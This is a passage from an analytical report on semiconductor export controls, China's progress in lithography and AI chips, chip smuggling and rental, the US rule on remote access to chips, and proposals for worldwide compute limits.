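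China has made the most progress in etching, deposition and polishing, and its main gaps are in lithography and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that China's shares of the world markets for polishing tools and dry-etching tools each rose by eight percentage points between 2019 and 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), the Chinese company Naura overtook KLA in 2025 to become the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment.

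### How an EUV machine works, and why it is hard to copy

A lithography machine shrinks a pattern from a master copy, called a mask, onto the wafer. The finest lines it can print depend on the light and the optics:

*R* = *k*₁ × λ / *NA*

*R* is half the distance between neighbouring lines, λ is the wavelength of the light, and *NA* describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor *k*₁ depends on technique and can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. Immersion machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put a thin layer of water over the wafer, which raises *NA* to 1.35. Their limit is therefore about 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even with an *NA* of only 0.33, the limit is about 10. (Names like "7-nanometre" are labels for generations of chips and do not give the size of any particular part.)

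A fab can print finer patterns on an immersion machine by multipatterning, which means exposing the wafer several times and placing each set of lines between the previous ones. This takes more machine time, and a small misalignment between exposures can ruin a chip, so each working chip costs more.

EUV light is very hard to produce. ASML's machine drops about 50,000 beads of molten tin per second and hits each with a powerful laser, which turns the tin into a hot plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. Even an excellent mirror reflects only about 70 percent of it. After ten mirrors less than 3 percent is left, so ASML needs sources of about 600 watts.

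The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* reports that each of ASML's EUV machines has more than 100,000 components and that the company's supply network includes 5,100 companies. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, each of which takes months to produce. ASML's contracts forbid its core suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else.

Getting all the parts to work together reliably takes even longer. ASML began shipping demonstration machines in 2006, but chip-makers did not use EUV in commercial production until 2019. In between, engineers used money from Intel, Samsung and TSMC to run wafer after wafer and find out why chips failed. Canon and Nikon had long made lithography machines but never succeeded with EUV. VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* describes the development of EUV as a 30-year race.

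### What the three governments restrict

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block EUV sales to China, and no EUV machine has legally entered China since. In October 2022, it also restricted American tools and technical support for advanced Chinese fabs. In 2023, Japan added licence requirements for 23 kinds of equipment, and the Netherlands added them for ASML's better immersion machines. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the United States has not substantially updated its rules since December 2024.

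These rules came too late to stop China from building up a stock of DUV machines. It imported about 180 between 2021 and 2024, and it can still buy a 2015 immersion model that can make 7-nanometre chips. ASML and Tokyo Electron are also allowed to service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, though American companies are not.

Buyers have also got around rules that depend on how they use a machine. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* summarizes an investigation by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS's sources said that two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, bought American tools by promising to make only older kinds of chip. SMIC, China's largest contract chip-maker, needed those tools for its 7-nanometre production.

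Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close such gaps. The bill would ban sales of immersion machines to anyone in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It would also refuse licences by default for other equipment, parts and support for five named companies, including SMIC and Huawei. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules before the United States applied its own to their companies.

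In July, lawmakers moved to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence bill, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By early December, the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed had agreed (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. Negotiators had also softened the servicing provision to require ASML to get American permission to maintain restricted machines, rather than ban it from doing so.

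Ending ASML's support for its machines already in China could matter more than the ban on new sales, because those machines produce every advanced chip that China now makes. Chinese fabs are already preparing to lose that support by hiring independent engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market.

### What Chinese factories can produce

SMIC makes its best chips with multipatterning on ASML's immersion machines. Its newest process, N+3, produces the processor in a recent Huawei phone. The AI Futures Project finds that SMIC has been trying to make 5-nanometre chips but apparently gets too few working ones from each wafer. Huawei's Ascend AI chips use an improved 7-nanometre process. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* places that process about two generations behind the one used for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

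SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the estimate conservative. In early 2025 CSIS put the yield, the share of chips that fully work, at about 20 percent. Even at that yield, 50,000 wafers would be enough for 400,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips each month. On paper, each chip does roughly 80 percent as many operations per second as an H100. A year's output would be nearly 4 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 20 million in the whole world in 2026.

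Huawei shares SMIC's chip-making capacity with other customers, and its processors are of little use for AI without fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). That figure includes chips made with foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory production should catch up somewhat by 2030.

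For a worldwide limit on hardware, total compute is a more useful measure than the number of chips sold in China. The research firm IDC found that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators there in the first half of 2026 and Nvidia 678,000, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026), an article in a Chinese state-run newspaper. But Nvidia sells most of its chips elsewhere, and the best of those are much faster than Huawei's.

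Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting many of them into what it calls a super-node. The company claimed at its September conference that customers had installed over 1,000 super-nodes with the 910C (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). If each contains 384 chips, like the version Huawei introduced in 2025, they add up to about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5 percent of the world's stock. That would be enough for a very large training run, though the system would use more electricity than one built from Nvidia's chips.

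CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, had revenue of $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about seven times as much as a year earlier and roughly 9 percent of the world's DRAM revenue. Most of the increase came from the memory shortage, which raised prices. If CXMT's prices rose in line with the world average, to about four and a half times their level a year earlier, its output grew by only around 60 percent.

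That is still fast growth, but making HBM differs from making ordinary DRAM because it requires vertical connections through every chip in the stack. Buyers outside China also depend on very few suppliers. When OpenAI wanted memory for its Stargate data centres, it went to SK Hynix and Samsung. According to IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' society, the two companies aimed to supply 900,000 wafers a month, more than double the world's HBM capacity at the time.

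### How long it would take to replace ASML

Chinese companies have begun making immersion machines in small numbers. The state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna planned about five for 2026 and 20 for 2027, while ASML supplies roughly 130 in a typical year. Nobody has published how many wafers the Chinese machines process per hour or how accurately they align exposures. Many of the machines' critical parts come from Japan, and late deliveries limited the 2026 total.

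TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that UBS analysts expect large-scale production of Chinese immersion machines within two to five years, but no Chinese EUV machine for at least a decade. The AI Futures Project forecasts a later date for immersion, around 2035, partly because its milestone is fabs using the machines commercially to make 7-nanometre chips. A factory could produce many machines before then that are good enough only for older generations of chips.

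China has a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. According to a Reuters investigation described in Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, a team that included former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and contains parts from older ASML machines. It can generate EUV light but has not made a working chip. The government wants it to make one by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

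China's light sources are also still too weak. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, a start-up called Langdao Silex presented a source of only 15 watts in October 2026 and promised to commercialize it within three to five years. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. Another Korean professor thinks state-funded projects announce prototypes because they need to show results. Both explanations are plausible, but the progress could still be real.

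The AI Futures Project uses two methods to derive its dates from how long the same steps took elsewhere. The first method assumes China will need as long as the rest of the industry did, counting from the start of its effort. For EUV, the industry needed 23 years, from 1997 to 2020, and China arguably began in earnest in 2015 or 2021. The second method compares China's best current machine, a prototype in Shenzhen, with older ASML machines. The prototype resembles ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which came 12 to 14 years before commercial 5-nanometre production.

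| Method | Immersion machines in commercial 7 nm production | EUV machines in commercial 5 nm production |
|---|---|---|
| Years since development began | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Comparison with old ASML machines | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

These ranges look more precise than they are, because they rest almost entirely on one company's history. There are good reasons to expect China to move faster. It knows which approach worked, so it can skip dead ends such as ASML's early attempt to use xenon instead of tin. It can also hire ASML's former staff, steal documents and take old machines apart. Its main national chip fund has about $48 billion for its current phase. Increasingly capable AI could help too, especially with software and simulation.

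There are also reasons to expect delays. ASML worked with the best chip-makers in the world, while SMIC has less experience and can't buy the best tools for the other steps in chip-making. Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the photoresist for even the older DUV methods and have barely started on resist for EUV. A single missing material could hold up the whole machine or leave it dependent on Japan.

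Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. This fits the later dates for commercial EUV, since ASML's machines were arguably pre-commercial for 13 years. China seems unlikely to have commercial EUV before the mid-2030s, but it would not be surprising if it made a few working chips with EUV before 2030.

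### Whether the controls are slowing China or helping it

Critics argue that the controls give China a reason to build its own industry and shield that industry from foreign competition while it learns. Chinese fabs bought 35 percent of their equipment from domestic companies in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. The memory-maker YMTC got about half its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted sales to it in 2022, and it is now moving to fabs built mainly with Chinese tools. Industry observers cited in the state-run Global Times expect this shift to continue whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

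Supporters of export controls reply that China was going to build its own chip industry anyway and that the controls have kept it well behind. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* finds that domestic efforts have not meaningfully narrowed the gap in lithography, and attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to ASML machines bought before the restrictions.

China wanted its own lithography industry before the United States tried to block EUV sales. The Chinese government backed the founding of the lithography company SMEE in 2002, started another lithography programme in 2008 and made domestic EUV a goal in its "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015. Some later efforts look like responses to American pressure. Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020, and SiCarrier, a toolmaker linked to Huawei, was founded in 2021.

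The critics have a stronger case when they argue that American controls gave Chinese toolmakers a protected market. The early programmes achieved little partly because Chinese fabs did not want the machines. SMEE sold about $50 million worth of one model in the early 2010s, then dropped it for lack of interest. As long as a fab could buy from ASML, choosing a Chinese machine meant fewer working chips and slower production. SMIC is now testing Chinese immersion machines, which gives their makers the experience with real wafers that SMEE never had. Since the end of 2025, Beijing has also required new production lines to get at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers. Beijing might have imposed that rule without American controls, but complying would have cost the fabs much more.

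A protected market does not solve the hardest problems quickly, though. Foreign restrictions have been tightest on lithography machines, yet domestic models made up only 18 percent of China's purchases of them in 2025, and those were mostly for older chips and packaging. In March 2026 senior Chinese chip executives called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". The controls have probably both set back China's production of AI chips by several years and brought forward the date when it no longer needs foreign suppliers. The setback matters more if the goal is to delay AGI by a few years, but China's earlier independence may matter more if a limit is meant to last for decades.

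### More fabs that depend on the same suppliers

Other governments are paying to spread production too. The United States set aside about $39 billion for factory subsidies in its 2022 CHIPS Act, and TSMC began making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona at the end of 2024. Japan has subsidized a TSMC factory in Kumamoto and a new company, Rapidus, which aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips from 2027. TSMC and its partners are building a factory in Dresden with German support, but it will use older processes to make chips mainly for cars and industry. Intel cancelled a far more advanced German factory in 2025, even though Germany had offered subsidies.

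These new fabs make a worldwide limit harder to agree on, because each host government would have to accept idle factories and lost jobs. But they don't make production much harder to monitor, because all advanced fabs need ASML's EUV machines. ASML makes only about 70 of these a year, at $200 million to $300 million each, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*. Inspectors could track hundreds of huge machines much more easily than millions of accelerators.

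Stopping sales of new chip-making machines would limit growth in capacity but leave existing fabs running. To reduce output, suppliers would also have to withhold maintenance, spare parts and materials such as photoresist, or governments would have to order fabs to close.

Such a limit would also restrain the supplier countries, unless they all abandoned it together. ASML assembles the EUV machines in the Netherlands, but the mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany and the light sources from Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013. If China needs more than a decade to replace these suppliers, a smaller country would probably need longer, and even the United States would need years to replace Zeiss. But if the supplier countries agreed to abandon the limit, they could resume production with machines they already had.

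A state that broke away might not need EUV. SMIC could in principle make millions of H100-equivalents a year with the immersion machines already in its fabs, if it had enough memory and could keep the machines working. To prevent that, a worldwide limit would also have to cover immersion machines, which fabs everywhere use to make ordinary chips for cars, phones and household appliances.

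## What controls on AI chip sales have done since 2022

American rules on chip-making tools limit the AI chips that China can make. Other American rules limit the chips it can buy and, since November 2026, rent. These rules are the largest attempt so far to keep computing power from AI developers, but they apply only to some countries, and American companies have kept buying as many chips as they could get.

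### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs American export controls, issued its first rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Sellers needed a licence to send China any chip that exceeded two limits, one on its processing speed and one on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. BIS now measures speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, compared with the 2022 limit of 4,800.

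Because the controls covered only chips that exceeded both limits, Nvidia could sell China the H800, a version of the H100 that was just as fast at AI arithmetic but had slower connections. BIS closed this gap a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the new rule replaced the connection test with a limit on performance density (TPP divided by chip area). It also extended licensing to 43 countries to keep Chinese buyers from ordering through them. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP but faster memory, so it is much better at running models than at training them.

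The Biden administration's BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before the administration ended (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easy terms for 18 favoured countries and quotas for many others. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but the Trump administration announced that month it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*).

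The rules for China itself then changed direction several times. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, and Nvidia later agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS loosened the rules further. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for H200 licences with case-by-case review. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and is as fast, with a TPP nearly seven times that of the H20.

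The US government takes 25 percent of these sales. Beijing discourages its companies from buying American chips, though it made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) criticized US policy as inconsistent because Washington was reopening sales to China while Congress was considering a ban on renting China the same kind of chip.

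These reversals make it hard to measure what the controls did, because they were not one fixed policy. A Chinese developer could legally buy a chip nearly as fast as an H100 in 2023, only the H20 in 2024, and an H200 in 2026 if both governments agreed.

### The rule on rented chips

Export law covers goods, software and technology. A Chinese company that rents an H100 in Malaysia over the internet receives none of these, and BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity this way needed no licence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that such rentals were legal even when the data centre was in the United States. It describes cloud companies investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, with much of the capacity reserved for Chinese customers under contracts of five to seven years.

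The House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict Chinese developers' rental of chips abroad, but it never became law. Pressure for restrictions grew after the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model called Kimi K3 in July 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August BIS was mapping how Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips abroad.

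*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, dated 15 November 2026, announced a rule that became public on 16 November and took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give companies based in China more than 12 million TPP in total. The same limit applies to companies based in Macau and in other countries under an American arms embargo, and to foreign subsidiaries of all these companies.

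A total of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a rounded figure of 750, citing TechCrunch. At full speed, 750 H100s would need about two months to perform the 4×10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek's September 2025 model, and 21 years to perform the 5×10^26 FLOP of that year's largest runs. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for serious research without a licence, but far too few to train a leading model. It can't avoid the limit by spreading one job over several buildings, because BIS adds together "linked data centers" that share work.

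Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already abroad. If their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". If a data centre won't say who its customers are, BIS presumes that its supplier knows of a violation.

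A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

The rule has large gaps. It requires no licence for computing that only ranks or suggests content, such as the videos TikTok shows its users. It also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, though the newsletter ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of the rule, since BIS had supported a bill to give it such powers. BIS is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the text.

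### What got through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought China between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total AI compute. The lower end of that range is fairly secure, because indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000.

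Customs records offer some evidence of large-scale smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Countries often record the same trade differently for innocent reasons, so the gap is not a reliable measure of how much was smuggled.

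Records that name restricted chips account for only a tiny fraction of Epoch AI's estimate, but smugglers have strong reason to keep the names of chips out of their paperwork. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), an investigation for the nonprofit C4ADS, traced chips through Chinese universities, Southeast Asian traders and companies with hidden owners. According to Tom's Hardware, it found university purchases of 56 chips worth $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, and shipments through Southeast Asia worth $13.4 million between 2022 and 2025.

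Inspections have been rare, and inspectors have been easy to fool. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says that the United States had only eight export-control officers abroad in 2025, one of them in Southeast Asia. In December 2025, an officer visited a warehouse in that region to inspect a company's Nvidia servers. According to an indictment, the company had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China and showed the officer dummy machines bearing stickers peeled off the real ones. The US government expects to have 20 officers by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later.

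The best-known case of alleged smuggling involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Investigators suspect that some of them went to China. Others ran in Southeast Asian data centres that legally served Chinese customers, so the company's total purchases are a poor measure of how much it may have smuggled.

According to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The government did not ban unlicensed sales to Megaspeed until 24 November 2026.

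This record is discouraging for a government that wants to enforce a limit on AI chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is only about 3 percent of the world's stock, but if one owner had them all in one place, they could perform 5×10^26 FLOP in nine days at full speed. In practice they are scattered among many buyers, so they are much more useful for running models and smaller experiments than for one huge training run.

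By 2026, renting chips was at least as important to China as smuggling them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, estimated in October that China got 24 percent of its AI compute from rentals and 22 percent from smuggling. ChinaTalk's November model puts rentals at about a fifth of the total, but a third of the compute usable for training the most advanced models (about 1.2 million H100-equivalents), because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than most Chinese-made ones. Most of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

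Estimates of China's total AI compute vary a lot. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that China had access to an eighth of the world's AI compute, or about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of it rented. IFP's figure in October was 4.6 million, and the shares in ChinaTalk's November model imply about 6 million. China acquired chips during those months, but much of the difference probably comes from changes in method. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

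### How many months the rental rule might add

ChinaTalk measures the effect of the rule in months of compute delay. If Chinese companies reach in June the level of compute they would otherwise have reached in March, the delay is three months. ChinaTalk's model counts chips, including rented ones, in clusters of more than 2,000, since leading AI models need large clusters.

The estimated delay depends mostly on the share of rented compute that the rule stops, which ChinaTalk calls its reach. Reach depends on how much rented compute the rule covers, how many licences BIS approves, and how much leaks through intermediaries. If the rule covers 90 percent of rented compute, BIS approves a fifth of that, and a quarter of the rest leaks, reach is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 54 percent. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly over a month of delay,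 measured at the end of 2028, so the headline estimate of six months corresponds to a reach of about half.

A simpler calculation shows where such numbers come from. Let *s* be the rented share of China's usable compute, *e* the reach of the rule, and *g* the factor by which compute grows each year. The rule leaves China with a fraction 1 − *se* of the compute it would have had. Growth makes up the loss in

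ln[1/(1 − *se*)] / ln *g* years.

According to the Russian site ServerNews, IFP expects China's compute to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million by the end of 2027. If that growth takes about a year, *g* is 1.9.

| Reach of the rule | Delay if a third of usable compute would be rented | Delay if half would be rented |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 months | 2.5 months |
| 50% | 3.4 months | 5.3 months |
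| 100% | 7.5 months | 12.8 months |

ChinaTalk's estimate is close to the last column, even though rentals make up only a third of usable compute today. That would make sense if rentals grew faster than China's other sources, as IFP expects. Before the rule, IFP forecast that rentals would rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million in 2027. Without them, China would have 6 million instead of 8.8 million, a delay of about seven months at the same growth rate.

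The delay keeps growing only if the rented share would have kept growing. A rule that permanently removes a third of a country's compute without changing its growth rate delays the country by a fixed number of months. To increase the delay every year, a government would have to slow that growth, for example by hindering chip-making.

Actual reach could be much lower than half. DayOne, which operates the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this company is ByteDance, which also trains advanced models. If BIS accepts that most of this computing is used only to recommend videos, much of the rented compute will escape the controls. Industry officials told the Wall Street Journal that some operators that served only Chinese customers may also find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China.

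There were early signs of an effect. In early November, shortly before the rule, Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns. A day after the rule took effect, Damac, a data-centre operator from Dubai, gave up a deposit to get out of a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, roughly as much compute as China rents in total. BIS returned the applications without a decision. Rhodium Group's 2 December research note, *Recursive Self-Denial*, describes a middle path between deal-making with Beijing and strict enforcement as the most likely.

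### Far fewer chips, but only months behind

Despite the compute gap, Chinese models are close to American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are now mostly Chinese, and Epoch AI has estimated their lag at about four months. On cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute has found a lag of four to seven months.

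The size of the gap between American and Chinese models depends on the test, though. In March 2026 the best American model was only 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a site where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American answer about 56 percent of the time. But a weaker model may answer everyday questions just as well, so this test can hide a large difference on hard tasks. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that a joint American and British assessment found the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly worse at cyber tasks than the newest American models.

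80,000 Hours also says that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power. The figure probably compares the compute used to train leading models, which is how ServerNews describes it. It can't refer to all chips, because if China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, 16 times as many would be 74 million, far more than Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million for the whole world, even allowing for a year of rapid growth.

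The controls did not cause all of this gap. Goldman Sachs projected that the big American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for the big Chinese ones. Even with free trade in chips, the Chinese companies would probably have bought far fewer than the American ones. But they might have spent more if they could have bought better chips, so the controls may explain some of the difference in spending.

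If both countries used equally good methods, a 16-fold disadvantage in compute would put China about 14 months behind, twice the measured lag. That is how long effective compute takes to grow 16-fold (ln 16/ln 10.8 years) at the growth rates reported earlier, 3.6 times a year for compute and 3 times for algorithms. IFP's own analysis gives 13 months, according to Heffernan.

IFP attributes the difference to distillation. A Chinese company can give an American model many thousands of hard problems and train its own model on the answers, without paying to train the American one. In April 2026 a House committee accused Chinese developers of extracting American capabilities "through industrial-scale fraud" (Pearson, 2026, *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*). The Chinese government rejects such accusations.

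Distillation surely explains some of the shortfall, but the gap between 13 months and 6.5 doesn't measure how much, because other things would also shrink the lag. Chinese developers may have better methods than American ones, or more compute than outsiders think, since estimates vary widely. They may also tune their models to do well on published tests. And they can read the research that American companies and universities publish, which helps them even if they never query an American model.

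### What DeepSeek did with fewer chips

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that responded to a shortage of chips by developing better methods. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. Later that year, DeepSeek published its V3 model, trained on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had made with slower connections to comply with the first rule.

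The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report describes several ways to cope with that restriction. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication with other chips, and they arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit. V3 also has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, not counting salaries or earlier experiments.

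This is good evidence that developers can work around a badly chosen limit, but weaker evidence that chip shortages speed up research overall. Working around slow connections between chips took time that DeepSeek's engineers could have spent on something else, and saving money gives American companies a strong reason to train efficiently too. V3 also provides little evidence about the later rules, because the H800 was legal to buy until October 2023.

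Chinese developers keep saying they need more compute. In its paper on V3.2, a model from late 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading American models because it was trained with less compute, and that it planned to use more. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research on its next models. These developers have an interest in looser controls, but also in seeming competitive, so their admissions are fairly credible.

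A shortage can also change what companies try to build. Chan told Congress that limits on compute and capital were among the reasons Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models, on getting businesses to use AI, and on robots and other machines. If developers focus less on AGI because they lack the resources for the training runs, the controls delay it in a way that test scores don't measure.

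Chinese companies still depend on foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* looked at 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024, apparently all Chinese, and found that over 90 percent were trained on Western hardware. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who thinks six leading models from four Chinese companies show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which those companies could only have rented or smuggled.

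### Whether the controls slow the race or sharpen it

Nobody has slowed the leaders in this period, and holding back a country that is already behind does not postpone the first AGI. The controls are therefore evidence of how well governments can keep chips from a particular country and how far that country then falls behind, but not of what a worldwide limit would do.

AGI might even arrive slightly sooner. Data-centre owners in Southeast Asia who lose Chinese customers are looking for American ones, which are short of computing power at home. Suppose that all 1.2 million H100-equivalents rented by Chinese customers went to developers outside China, who had 15 million before. Those developers' compute would rise by 8 percent. If it doubles every year, that is about six weeks of growth, whereas China would lose several months.

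80,000 Hours argues that the controls could still slow the whole race. If China keeps up only by using American chips and copying American models, its progress would slow too if American companies paused and the government cut off China's access to both. The United States would then have a lead it could use to make AI safe. That would weaken the argument, made by many Americans, that their country can't slow down because China would overtake it. The case for a pause is stronger if distillation explains most of why China is so close behind, and weaker if Chinese methods are better than expected. It also depends on the United States using its lead to work on safety, and so far American officials have mostly talked about keeping the lead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts".

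Miller's *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* defends the controls for a different reason: they preserve American power. It also mentions an argument for letting China rent chips. If a country depends on rented chips, their owner has some leverage over it, because the owner can threaten to cut off access. The November rule uses up part of that leverage, which might have helped in negotiations over a joint slowdown.

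Others think the controls intensify the race. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that as American rules tightened, Chinese companies brought their own chips into use faster and open models designed to save compute became more popular. Such models make chip limits less effective everywhere, because anyone can download them and copy the methods. The timing fits this account, but companies trying to win customers from richer American rivals would have found cheap open models attractive anyway.

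The rental rule also gives Chinese developers more reason to copy or steal models they can no longer train. ChinaTalk asks whether they will now try harder to steal the parameters of American models. A stolen model would save them the entire cost of training, and they could run many copies of it on the 750 H100s they can still rent at a single site without a licence.

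## Proposals for worldwide limits on compute

Export controls leave the leading countries free to buy as many chips as they can afford. A worldwide limit would restrict them too, but no government has tried one, so the only evidence comes from proposals. Three prominent proposals focus on large clusters of AI accelerators and differ mainly in how much training they would allow.

### Three designs

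The shortest and bluntest proposal is in Yudkowsky's 2023 essay. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs and the shutdown of the large clusters. Governments would also cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower the cap over the years as training methods become more efficient. He gave no figure for the cap. Governments would track every graphics chip sold and be willing to bomb a data centre run in breach of the rules. He thought making superhuman AI safe could well take 30 years or more.

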